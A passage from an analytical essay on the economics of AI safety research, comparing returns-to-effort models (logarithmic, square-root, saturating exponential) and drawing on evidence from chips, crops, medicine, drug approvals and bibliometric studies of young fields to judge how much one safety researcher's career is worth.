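In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used the forum comment's range in a calculator that compares a career in AI safety with donating to charity. The student wrote that the effect of safety research was the input they were least confident about, and that nobody had measured it empirically. The comment was the only framework they could find, and they chose the bottom of its range, a 5% proportional reduction per doubling, as the default.

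The other defaults are a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and a field total of about 15,000 researcher-years. A graduate starting in 2029 adds about 1.7 researcher-years before the arrival of advanced AI, after a discount for inexperience. The calculator counts only 30% of this, because someone else might have done the job as well. These inputs give:

1. The career adds 1.7/15,000, or about 0.011%, to the effort stock.
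2. At 5% per doubling, this removes about 0.00084% of the risk.
3. With a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, the career has about a 1 in 16 million chance of averting it, or 1 in 53 million after the allowance for replacement.
4. The student puts about 90 billion lives at stake, most of them in future generations, so the career saves about 1,700 lives in expectation.
5. A donor would pay about $5,400 to save a life through the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, after the student's discount for what AI may do to the value of those donations. Matching the career would therefore take about $9.2 million, or $2.5 million for each of its 3.6 years.

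The student's published answer is $5.1 million a year, about twice what the listed inputs imply. In the sensitivity analysis, lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% should reduce the answer by about 40%, but the student reports a fall of about 80%, from $5.1 million to $1 million. The total also depends heavily on the value placed on future people. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today would reduce the figure recomputed from the listed inputs to about $230,000 a year.

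With both calculations in the same form, we can see why their answers differ so much:

| Input | Denkenberger and colleagues | 2026 calculator | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 5.4% | 0.75% | × 7.2 |
| Proportional risk reduction per doubling | 3% | 5% | × 0.6 |
| Share of the effort stock that one career adds | 1/500 | 1.7/15,000 | × 18 |
| Multiplier for attracting or replacing others | 2.3 | 0.3 | × 7.7 |
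| Chance that one career averts the catastrophe | 1 in 93,000 | 1 in 53 million | about 570 in total |

Both calculations assume logarithmic returns and use similar guesses about the effect of a doubling. They differ most in what counts as the existing stock and how much of it one career represents. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value is proportional to 1/E, where E is the existing stock, so an 18-fold difference in one career's share of the stock produces an 18-fold difference in the answer.

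Both also assume that safety research helps. A commenter on the calculator argued that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The student proposed a version with a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, so the answer changes much less than the objection might suggest. Someone who thought harm and benefit were equally likely and equally large would get an expected reduction of zero, whatever curve the model used.

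### An economist's curve

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, is a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the study of crops, medicine and chips that 80,000 Hours cites for diminishing returns. When Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, needed a curve for AI risk, he chose a saturating exponential:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. N is now the population, and x is the amount each person spends, so total spending is Nx. As spending grows, the risk approaches a floor of (1 − φ)δ₀, whereas on a logarithmic curve it would keep falling with each doubling of spending.

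Since α is hard to judge directly, Jones replaces it with ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. He sets ξ at 0.5 and varies it between 0 and 0.99. He doesn't derive either the value or the exponential form from data. His baseline case assumes that the risk without spending is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that the catastrophe would come after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

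Jones then calculates how much to spend on safety before another dollar would be worth more as consumption. He values an American life at $10 million and ignores future generations. In the March 2025 draft, the best amount in the baseline case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

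These results are hard to reconcile with the draft's own value of life. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than a third of its cost, and each further year's GDP reduces the risk by less. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. If that value is divided by ten to match, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The argument that governments should spend several per cent of GDP therefore holds only with a higher risk, more effective spending or some weight on future generations.

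With Jones's curve, the best amount to spend can be nothing, because the curve's slope is finite at zero spending. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. On a logarithmic curve, the first units of effort are extremely valuable, so some spending is always worthwhile if the field is small enough.

At the current scale of AI safety, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 800. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that another $3 billion, on top of the first $3 billion, removes 3% of the risk. In Jones's baseline case, $3 billion, about a ten-thousandth of a year's US GDP, removes about 0.0036% of the risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% and each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the $3 billion is worth about $1 trillion using Denkenberger and colleagues' assumption, but only about $1.2 billion, less than it costs, using Jones's.

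Yet the two models give similar results for very large budgets. Going from $3 billion to a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling removes 3% of the remaining risk, together they remove about a third of it, compared with a quarter in Jones's baseline. Jones's exponential model spreads that benefit almost evenly over the whole $29 trillion, while in the logarithmic model much more of it comes from the first few billion.

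So the shape of the curve matters little if the estimator's guess is about the next doubling of the budget, but it can change the value of the next dollar by a factor of several hundred if the guess is about a budget thousands of times larger.

Neither guess comes from data on mature fields. Denkenberger and colleagues cite earlier work for the logarithmic form but give no source for the 3%, and the student's 5% comes from a range that a forum commenter offered only as an illustration. Records of chips or crop yields might show that equal steps of progress need equal multiples of effort, but they contain no data on how far a step in alignment research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The researcher Thomas Kwa has argued from theory that tractability varies less between problems than people tend to think, which would narrow the range of plausible guesses. But even someone who accepts the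 transfer argument in full has to choose a number from a range like 0.1% to 10%, and so far everyone has chosen it by judgment.

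## What the data from semiconductors, agriculture and medicine measure

Estimates of a safety researcher's value rely on guesses about what doubling research effort achieves. The shape of the curve relating effort to progress seems to have better support, because economists have measured both in several mature fields. In the main source, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year, as many theories of economic growth assume. In almost every case they examined, steady improvement took more and more researchers.

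The data from all three fields measure research productivity, which is the yearly growth rate of an output, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If chips improve by 35% a year with 1,000 researchers and still improve by 35% a year with 18,000, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

The effective number of researchers is usually R&D spending divided by the average earnings of college-educated men. Clancy's short review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $80 million when scientists earn $80,000. Some of the money buys equipment, so this isn't a headcount.

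| Case | Period | Output | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23-fold (5.3-fold) | −9.9% (−6.2%) |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23-fold (7.3-fold) | −7.3% (−4.4%) |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 11-fold (1.7-fold) | −3.4% (+1.3%) |
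| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 6.1-fold (2.0-fold) | −6.1% (−3.3%) |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold (3.5-fold) | −5.1% (−0.6%) |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 16-fold (5.9-fold) | −10.1% (−6.8%) |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold (5.1-fold) | −7.2% (−3.7%) |

For crops, the main figures count only research on seeds, and the figures in brackets add research on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection. For diseases, the main figures count publications about clinical trials, and the figures in brackets count all publications.

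The chip data cover 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Many of them also did unrelated research, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of their spending went on semiconductors. Depending on the method, the industry's research effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but mainly because it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues measure output by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, and they treat this as constant, continuous growth of 35% a year.

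Crop yields grew much more slowly, by about 1.5% a year, and the results for crops depend heavily on what counts as research. Wheat research grew sixfold if it means breeding better seeds, but only twofold if it also includes crop protection, some of which only stops yields from falling. On the broader definition, research productivity in cotton rose.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output as the years of life saved by falling death rates, without converting them into a percentage, because US life expectancy at birth has risen linearly rather than exponentially since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. They had no good record of research spending by disease, so they counted publications. In 1985 each publication about a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. But between 1975 and the mid-1980s, research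 productivity in cancer had risen substantially. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find before they become harder.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity in broader data. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technology. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold while the growth of total factor productivity slowed, so research productivity fell 41-fold. Among publicly listed US companies, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, though it rose in a minority of them.

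### New drugs

Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the doubling of transistors every two years.

The decline in approvals per dollar closely resembles logarithmic returns. On a logarithmic curve, approvals per dollar are proportional to 1/E, where E is the effort stock. If the stock grows by a steady percentage each year, annual approvals stay constant even as spending rises. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010.

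Drug approvals have roughly doubled since then, and approvals per dollar have risen modestly. A logarithmic curve does not allow that rise, because it implies that approvals per dollar keep falling as the stock grows. The rise came partly because companies turned to rare diseases, where genetics makes it easier to match a drug to the patients it will help. Each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so the recovery is smaller when measured by patients treated rather than drugs approved. Bloom and colleagues also find a recovery in their drug series, which starts in 1970. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but in 2014 it was only a factor of 5 below its 1970 level.

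Scannell doubts that a shortage of ideas caused the long decline. When patents expire, drugs become cheap but remain just as effective, so each new drug has to compete with a growing stock of them. Nearly all antibiotics reached the market before 1970, and they left little commercial reason to look for more. Companies moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests poorly predict what will work in patients. Researchers also gave up some productive but unethical methods, such as the experiments doctors performed on many patients in the 1950s and 1960s.

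Returns in AI safety would diminish in the same way only if the field shared these causes or had others with a similar effect. Poor tests have a parallel in AI safety, since a model can pass an evaluation and still behave badly in use, but patent expiry has no obvious parallel.

Counting approvals also gives every drug equal weight. Scannell points out that the mRNA vaccines against COVID helped billions of people, whereas most new drugs are only slightly better than existing ones. A smooth curve of approvals therefore does not show that drug research meets Cotton-Barratt's condition that no single discovery dominates.

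### From growth rates to a returns curve

Bloom and colleagues tested whether research productivity is constant. If it were, each extra researcher-year would raise output by the same percentage, so returns would be linear in percentage terms. Their results are strong evidence against linear returns, but several different curves would produce falling research productivity. We need to relate output to effort directly to find out which one fits.

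Suppose output A grows at a steady rate g and effort E grows at a steady rate n:

A = A₀e^(gt) and E = E₀e^(nt)

The second equation gives t = ln(E/E₀)/n, and putting this into the first gives

A = A₀(E/E₀)^(g/n)

So output is proportional to effort raised to the power g/n. If annual effort has grown at rate n for a long time, the accumulated stock of effort also grows at rate n, so E can stand for either.

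For chips, g is about 35% and n about 6.8%, so density rises with roughly the fifth power of effort. Each doubling of effort multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 35, which is a little over five doublings. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(A) = constant + (g/n) ln(E)

This is the logarithmic curve, B = a + b ln(E), if the benefit B is the logarithm of density, meaning that every doubling of density is worth the same. If every extra transistor is worth the same instead, chips show steeply increasing returns.

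| Case | g | n | Power g/n | Output after effort doubles | Value of the next researcher-year after effort doubles, in units of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 | 35 times as high | 18 times as high |
| Corn, seed research only | 1.4% | 7.8% | 0.18 | 13% higher | 43% lower |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1.4% | 4.2% | 0.33 | 26% higher | 37% lower |
| US total factor productivity | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.35 | 27% higher | 36% lower |

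If the benefit is the logarithm of output, the value of the next researcher-year falls by 50% in every row. The choice of unit makes little difference for corn. Yields have grown so slowly that measuring gains in bushels or in percentage points gives almost the same result, and returns are fairly close to logarithmic in both. For chips, the next researcher-year is worth half as much as before if the benefit is the logarithm of output, but 18 times as much if the benefit is output itself.

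The power g/n is calculated from only two growth rates, so it can't show that the curve has this shape. The path between the start and end of the period is a better test. If effort rises 18-fold at a steady rate, it has risen about 4.2-fold halfway through the period. By then a logarithmic curve has reached half of its total gain, but a square-root curve has reached only a third. Transistor counts doubled at a fairly even pace, so the logarithm fits chips much better if progress is measured in doublings. Cancer fits neither curve, because the yearly gain rose to more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people around 1990 and then fell to about 60 in the 2000s, while the volume of research kept growing.

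Steady growth also makes it hard to tell whether research effort caused the progress. On a logarithmic curve, exponentially growing effort produces a straight line over time, and so does anything else that improves at a constant rate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways of estimating the relationship between research effort and progress. It calls dividing g by n the "naive" method and recommends it only for rough estimates. The paper also reports that measures of effort often fail to predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect.

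A funder deciding whether to support one more researcher needs to know how much progress that researcher would cause. If half of the growth in chip density came from advances that would have happened anyway, the power attributable to chip research would be about 2.6 instead of 5.1, and each researcher would be worth half as much.

### Which unit is right for safety?

Percentages are a natural unit in growth economics. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, in line with earlier growth models. They call this definition convenient and admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

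Some critics reject the definition. Clancy illustrates their view with a simplified example from US corn. From 1980 to 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was 1.5% of the yield in 1980 but only about 1% by 2008. Ideas therefore became harder to find only if progress is measured in percentage growth rather than bushels. Each unit of research added about the same number of bushels, which looks more like linear returns than logarithmic ones.

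The choice of unit also introduces a circularity. Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips, where percentage growth has been steady, and years of life for medicine, where the yearly gain has been steady. Erdil and colleagues model output as a power of effort. When it is unclear whether to use a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential, they explicitly suggest choosing the version that should grow exponentially when effort does. This is a sensible way to set up a model. But if effort has grown exponentially and you choose a unit in which progress has been steady, you will find logarithmic returns in that unit. That finding accurately describes the past, but it gives no reason to think the unit measures anything we value.

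For AI safety, the unit of progress has to be percentage points of risk. Safety researchers usually measure other things, such as how often a model misbehaves in tests, and steady progress on those measures need not reduce risk steadily.

Suppose that AI systems will cause x catastrophic failures on average and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−x). Halving x from 8 to 4 lowers this chance by only 1.8 percentage points, from 99.97% to 98.2%. Halving x from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance by 24 points, and halving x from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it by about 5. If every doubling of research effort halves x, returns are logarithmic when measured in halvings, but a doubling could lower the chance of a catastrophic failure by 2 points or by 24.

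The speed of progress matters just as much. If failure rates fell as quickly with effort as chip density rose, reducing x from 8 to 1 would take less than one doubling of effort. If they fell only as quickly as corn yields rose with seed research, it would take about 17 doublings. Both fields are standard examples of diminishing returns, and both curves are logarithmic in percentage terms. Describing returns to AI safety work only as "logarithmic" therefore omits the most important number, which is how much progress each doubling of effort produces.

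### Cotton-Barratt's examples

Cotton-Barratt's companion post supports the law of logarithmic returns with data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and historical progress in research. It appeared two years before the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper.

The drug approval data do measure research effort, in R&D spending, but an experience curve relates a product's cost to how much of it an industry has made in total. The best-known experience curve is Wright's law, from 1936. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* explains that under this law, each percentage increase in cumulative production brings a fixed percentage improvement in efficiency. Manufacturers learn by making things, and they can make more without doing more research. The benefit grows logarithmically with cumulative production only if every halving of cost is worth the same.

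Steady growth in production can also make it hard to tell from an experience curve what caused progress. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* describes Devendra Sahal's 1979 observation that if production grows exponentially, a law in which cost falls with production is equivalent to one in which cost falls with time. Production of many products has grown exponentially. The same algebra gives the power g/n for chips. Lower costs can also increase production, since a product that becomes cheaper will sell more.

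Quality of life depends on income, public services and many other things besides research. A logarithmic pattern in quality of life would therefore support a general tendency towards diminishing returns, but it would be weak evidence about research. The examples of historical progress are about research itself, although their reliability depends on the estimates of the effort behind that progress. Two of the four kinds of evidence directly concern research effort. The law was also meant to cover lobbying and industrial innovation, but the drug data are the most relevant to AI safety research, and they have the complications that Scannell describes.

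### Disputes over the count

Most of the debate about Bloom and colleagues' paper concerns whether ideas are becoming harder to find. The argument for applying its findings to AI safety also depends on the size and shape of the returns, which some replies leave open even when they settle the economists' question.

Two laboratories may do the same experiment, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues ignore this duplication in their main results. They reply that research productivity would still be falling even if effort had grown half as fast. That is a fair defence of their conclusion, but if effective effort in chip research grew by 3.4% a year instead of 6.8%, chip density rose with the tenth power of effective effort, not the fifth.

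Duplication also lowers the value of one more researcher today. In the model Erdil and colleagues use, a year's research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. With steady growth, an extra researcher-year adds λ times as much as the long-run curve suggests. Bloom and colleagues try λ = 3/4 as a check, and at that value the next researcher-year would be worth a quarter less.

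Differences in talent raise a similar problem. Dividing spending by wages should give less weight to weaker researchers, because they earn less. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that this adjustment may not be enough, since the latest person to join a field may be less productive than the average researcher. If so, part of the apparent fall in research productivity is due to weaker recruits. This matters when valuing an additional AI safety researcher, who may also differ from the average.

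The estimated returns also depend on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues argue that help from other fields cannot explain falling research productivity unless there was more of it in the early years, and they know of no evidence that there was. But even constant help is a problem for the returns curve, because dividing g by n credits all of the progress to the field's own researchers. Erdil and colleagues add that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. The choice of count can have a large effect. In the Intel figures, density rises with the power 2.6 when only Intel's research is counted, and with the power 7.3 under the narrowest count for the whole industry.

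Other critics question how output is measured. Clancy reports an objection from Henry Kressel, who accepts that doubling transistor counts has become harder but notes that much research went into other improvements, such as energy efficiency, which transistor counts don't measure. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that most technological progress comes from creating new kinds of technology rather than improving old ones, as when people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. If each technology runs into diminishing returns but new ones keep appearing, research as a whole could remain as productive as ever.

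Bloom and colleagues included broader measures because they anticipated this objection. Saving a year of life takes more research than it used to, even though medicine has moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy. The economy as a whole also needs more research to grow at the same rate. They concede that research that creates new products could still be as productive as before if all the extra research went into improving existing products, but they consider this unlikely.

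The broader measures also reflect influences that have little to do with ideas. For example, a firm's sales can grow because it enters a larger market. The economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes much of the slowdown in US productivity growth since 2000 to causes such as people spending more on services and moving less often for work. But the slowdown accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold fall in US research productivity. Growth in research effort accounts for the other factor of 23, so most of the fall would remain even if ideas had nothing to do with the slowdown.

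Research productivity could also fall because companies do more research to protect their market position, or because scientific institutions work less well than before. Clancy nevertheless finds that studies of firms in China and Germany, and of scientific papers and citations, show the same basic pattern with few exceptions. This is good evidence that steady percentage growth usually takes increasing effort, but much weaker evidence about the power of effort in any particular field. For corn, that power nearly doubles when the count of research includes crop protection.

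### Fields without a record

Bloom and colleagues chose cases that had one data series for progress and another for the research that produced it. They also looked at many technologies that lacked the research data. In slides for a talk on the paper, Bloom, Jones and Van Reenen list the internal combustion engine, aircraft speed, the price of light, solar panels and the cost of sequencing a human genome among the cases they considered. The price of light, for example, fell because of better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they did not know how to add up all the relevant research.

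Requiring a long record also favours fields where earlier increases in research effort produced progress. Companies put 18 times as much effort into chips because chips kept improving and customers kept wanting better ones. If density had stopped rising in 1975, companies would probably have cut their research, and economists would have no 43-year series to study. Aircraft speed is closer to this hypothetical case, since airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

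Bloom and colleagues apply the same filter to firms, mostly leaving out decades in which a firm's sales or other output shrank, though they get similar results when they relax this rule. Scannell warns of a related bias in studies of drug companies. Companies attract attention after a lucky success and then drift back towards the average, so the productivity of a sample of well-known companies will tend to fall even if the industry's does not.

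The data leave out fields that failed, so mature fields are probably too encouraging a guide to AI safety. Suppose five young fields look equally promising. In two of them, each doubling lowers some risk by one percentage point, and the other three stall and achieve nothing more. An economist who later studies only the two survivors will find one point per doubling. Someone who joins one of the five at the start should expect 0.4 points, so the survivors' record overstates the value of joining by a factor of 2.5. Nobody knows the real proportions. Funders may support AI safety because they fear a catastrophe, whether or not the research is making progress, so the field could keep growing after its returns had stalled, which would be unusual in a commercial industry.

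Some fields missing from the data are successes, however. If researchers solve a problem early and completely, they stop working on it, so there is no long record of diminishing returns either. Antibiotics came close to this commercially, because the early drugs worked so well that companies lost interest in developing more. An alignment method that worked reliably after a few more doublings of effort would also end the record early, and a researcher who helped find it would have achieved far more than a curve fitted to data on chips or corn could predict.

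## Whether young fields follow the same curve as mature ones

Claims about diminishing returns are often limited to established fields, which people forget when they apply them elsewhere. In *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, Gros uses 170 years of rising life expectancy and 50 years of improving weather forecasts to argue that science funding has diminishing returns, "at least in established fields". The records of chips, crops and medicine also begin after those fields had become established. AI safety is much smaller and younger, so we need to know what returns other fields had when they were starting out. Most of the evidence on young fields comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors.

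### Rescher's law and its exception

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, long before Cotton-Barratt used the same name. In Rescher's version, the number of first-rate results, F, grows with the logarithm of a field's total output, Q:

F = k ln(Q)

where k is a constant, so each doubling of total output adds the same number of first-rate results.

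Q measures output rather than effort, but this makes little difference. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) finds that the number of papers in a field grows as the number of authors raised to the power 1.09, so twice as many authors write about 2.13 times as many papers. Taking a logarithm turns that power into a constant multiplier, so if first-rate results grow with the logarithm of papers, they also grow with the logarithm of authors.

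*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tests that principle on 19th-century mathematics and physics. Wagner-Döbler measured effort by manpower and returns by the number of first-rate contributors rather than discoveries. His figures for physics come from an index of journal articles, which leaves out anyone who published only books, though he thinks such people were too few to matter.

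The data supported Rescher in both disciplines, except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. To illustrate the gap between the two laws with numbers from one of Wagner-Döbler's notes, suppose that a discipline has had 2,286 contributors, 90 of them first-rate, and that the total then doubles. The discipline gains about 8 more first-rate contributors under Rescher's formula and about 37 under a square-root law.

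On a logarithmic curve, a given percentage increase in manpower always adds the same number of first-rate contributors. Wagner-Döbler found that this ratio fluctuated strongly even in the later phases, which he attributes to the cyclical nature of scientific progress. The cycles had no fixed length, so nobody could have used them to predict the next good period. A curve that is logarithmic over a century can therefore still be a poor guide to the next doubling of manpower. AI safety has existed as an organised field for only a couple of decades, which could all fall within one upswing or downswing.

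The exception for early phases is suggestive but weak evidence about AI safety. Mathematics was more than two thousand years old by 1800, so the "early phase" in these data can't be the beginning of the field. Reputation is also an awkward measure of returns. If historians remember a roughly fixed number of people from each decade, and the number of authors grows exponentially, a logarithmic relationship will appear whatever those people achieved. When Wagner-Döbler instead looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms in 19th-century mathematics, he found constant or increasing returns. He suggests reading Rescher's principle as one of scientific "mass production", in which ordinary results multiply much faster than outstanding ones.

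### How much a square-root phase would matter

When the stock of effort quadruples, its marginal value falls to a quarter under logarithmic returns but only to half under a square-root law. A young field might follow a square-root curve at first and a logarithmic one later. The table shows the value of the next researcher-year as the stock grows, relative to its value today. In the last column, the field switches curves when the stock has quadrupled.

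| Effort stock, relative to today | Logarithmic | Square root | Square root, then logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 64 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1/32 |

In the last column, wrongly assuming logarithmic returns from the start undervalues later researchers by a factor of two, and the error stops growing once the field changes curves. In general, the error is the square root of the factor by which the stock grows before the change. If the square-root phase lasted until AI safety had a hundred times its present stock, the error would be at most a factor of ten.

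A square-root phase would also weaken the case for working early. In the earlier example, where dangerous AI arrives after either 5,000 or 50,000 researcher-years, a year of work done now was worth eleven times as much as one done between the two dates. On a square-root curve it is worth about four times as much.

Wagner-Döbler's exception is roughly what we would expect from the many-problem model, since Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithm can fail near the start of a field. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a field with 100 problems, marginal value halves when total effort rises from 10 units to 40, but falls 3.7-fold when effort rises from 200 to 800. The model does not account for early work that makes later work easier.

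### Early work that makes later work easier

The physicist and historian of science Gerald Holton built a simple model of that possibility in 1962. In it, explorers look for islands in a finite ocean. At first they find islands in proportion to the time they spend searching. Success attracts more explorers, the remaining islands run out, and people leave. Holton thought this described some narrow topics well. After Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that electric currents produce magnetic fields, researchers rushed to study the effect, but within about fifty years physicists had stopped expecting anything fundamental from it.

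Science as a whole has not run down in this way, so Holton added a second step, in which an island may turn out to be a peninsula of an unexplored continent. By 1912 physicists seemed to have learned the main facts about X-rays. Then Max von Laue and his colleagues discovered that crystals diffract them, which transformed the study of both. Each new branch progresses quickly at first and slows down later, but by then researchers have moved to the next one. Holton's best data came from particle accelerators. Each design improved quickly and then levelled off, but the record among all machines kept growing exponentially.

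In Holton's model, the returns curve depends on how often new branches open. Suppose every branch yields ten important results and then no more. If a new branch opens each time total effort doubles, returns are logarithmic. If one opens after every 1,000 researcher-years, returns are linear in the long run. If the tools from one branch make the next easier to explore, marginal returns rise. The model also requires researchers to learn from other specialities and be willing to move, so an extra researcher who stays on an exhausted branch adds very little.

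A study of six new fields found both increasing and decreasing returns, at least in the number of papers. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, related the number of new papers each year to the number of authors who entered the field that year:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant. If α is above 1, papers per new author rise as more people join.

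| Field | α | Change in papers per new author when the number of new authors doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, after about 1995 | 1.37 | +29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | +25% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | +9% |
| Quantum computing, before about 1994 | 1.00 | none |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | −9% |
| Prions | 0.78 | −14% |

Quantum computing is the most interesting case for AI safety. For years people had reasons to work on it but no technical breakthroughs to build on, and its returns were constant. In the mid-1990s Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that would let a quantum computer beat an ordinary one at certain tasks, and experimenters built the first small demonstrations. Returns then changed from constant to increasing. This looks like one of Holton's branches opening, although Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that intense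 funding and media attention may also explain the high values of α in quantum computing and nanotubes.

The analysis did not adjust for the quality of papers, which is a serious limitation here because a field could double its papers per author without solving anything more important. All six fields also grew large enough to study, so the sample omits young fields that never had a breakthrough.

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2022) comes a little closer to measuring quality. The study used papers from a large online repository to divide the histories of 72 fields in physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects into stages. Papers from the first stage were the most disruptive, meaning that later authors tended to cite them instead of the older work those papers drew on. But papers from the second stage, when a field is growing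 quickly and has not yet peaked, received the most citations. If citations track usefulness even roughly, the most useful work in a typical field came after the first few papers had defined it. Papers from the early period had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in the last stage.

Both findings fit a curve whose returns rise at first and diminish later. However, Singh and colleagues studied only fields with at least ten years of activity and a single clear peak, so they too left out fields that failed to grow. Disruption is also easier to achieve in a new field, because there is less earlier work to cite.

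### Crowded fields and small ones

Part of the fall in returns in mature fields may come from the number of papers published rather than from problems becoming harder. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that when a field publishes very many papers, any new idea has difficulty getting attention. Busy readers judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, and new ideas compete with one another before any can spread. They tested this on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

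In a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of about 0.25 with the next year's ranking. The correlation is 0.74 at 100,000 papers a year, so the most-cited papers change less from year to year. New papers also become less disruptive as subjects grow. The percentages in the table are Chu and Evans' estimates, and the counts are those percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

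| Papers per year | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

The counts are less discouraging than the percentages, because larger subjects still produce more disruptive papers in total. The first tenfold increase in size adds about 270 highly disruptive papers a year, and the second adds 240. These increases are nearly equal, as Rescher's law would predict, although the law concerns a field's cumulative output and these are annual figures.

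The same logarithm can't hold for very small fields, because it would mean that a subject with fewer than about 450 papers a year produces no highly disruptive work. Returns in small fields must follow some other curve, which agrees with Wagner-Döbler's exception. Three points, all read from fitted trends, are not enough to identify that curve.

Small subjects also tend to be young, so age rather than size might explain the pattern. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis cannot directly rule out the possibility that new fields explore widely until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas. But they find that size still matters after controlling for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers stabilises the list of most-cited work about as much as 15 years of ageing.

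If crowding causes some of the diminishing returns in large fields, returns in a field of a thousand people should diminish more slowly than the records of mature fields suggest. But AI safety may not get the full benefit of being small, because its researchers publish alongside the rest of machine learning. Artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, so a good idea in AI safety may have to compete for attention with tens of thousands of papers on other topics.

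### When there is nothing easy to do

The logarithmic curve makes early work extremely valuable, on the assumption that a small field still has easy problems left to solve. But a field can be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the obvious rewards, because they had no way to attack them.

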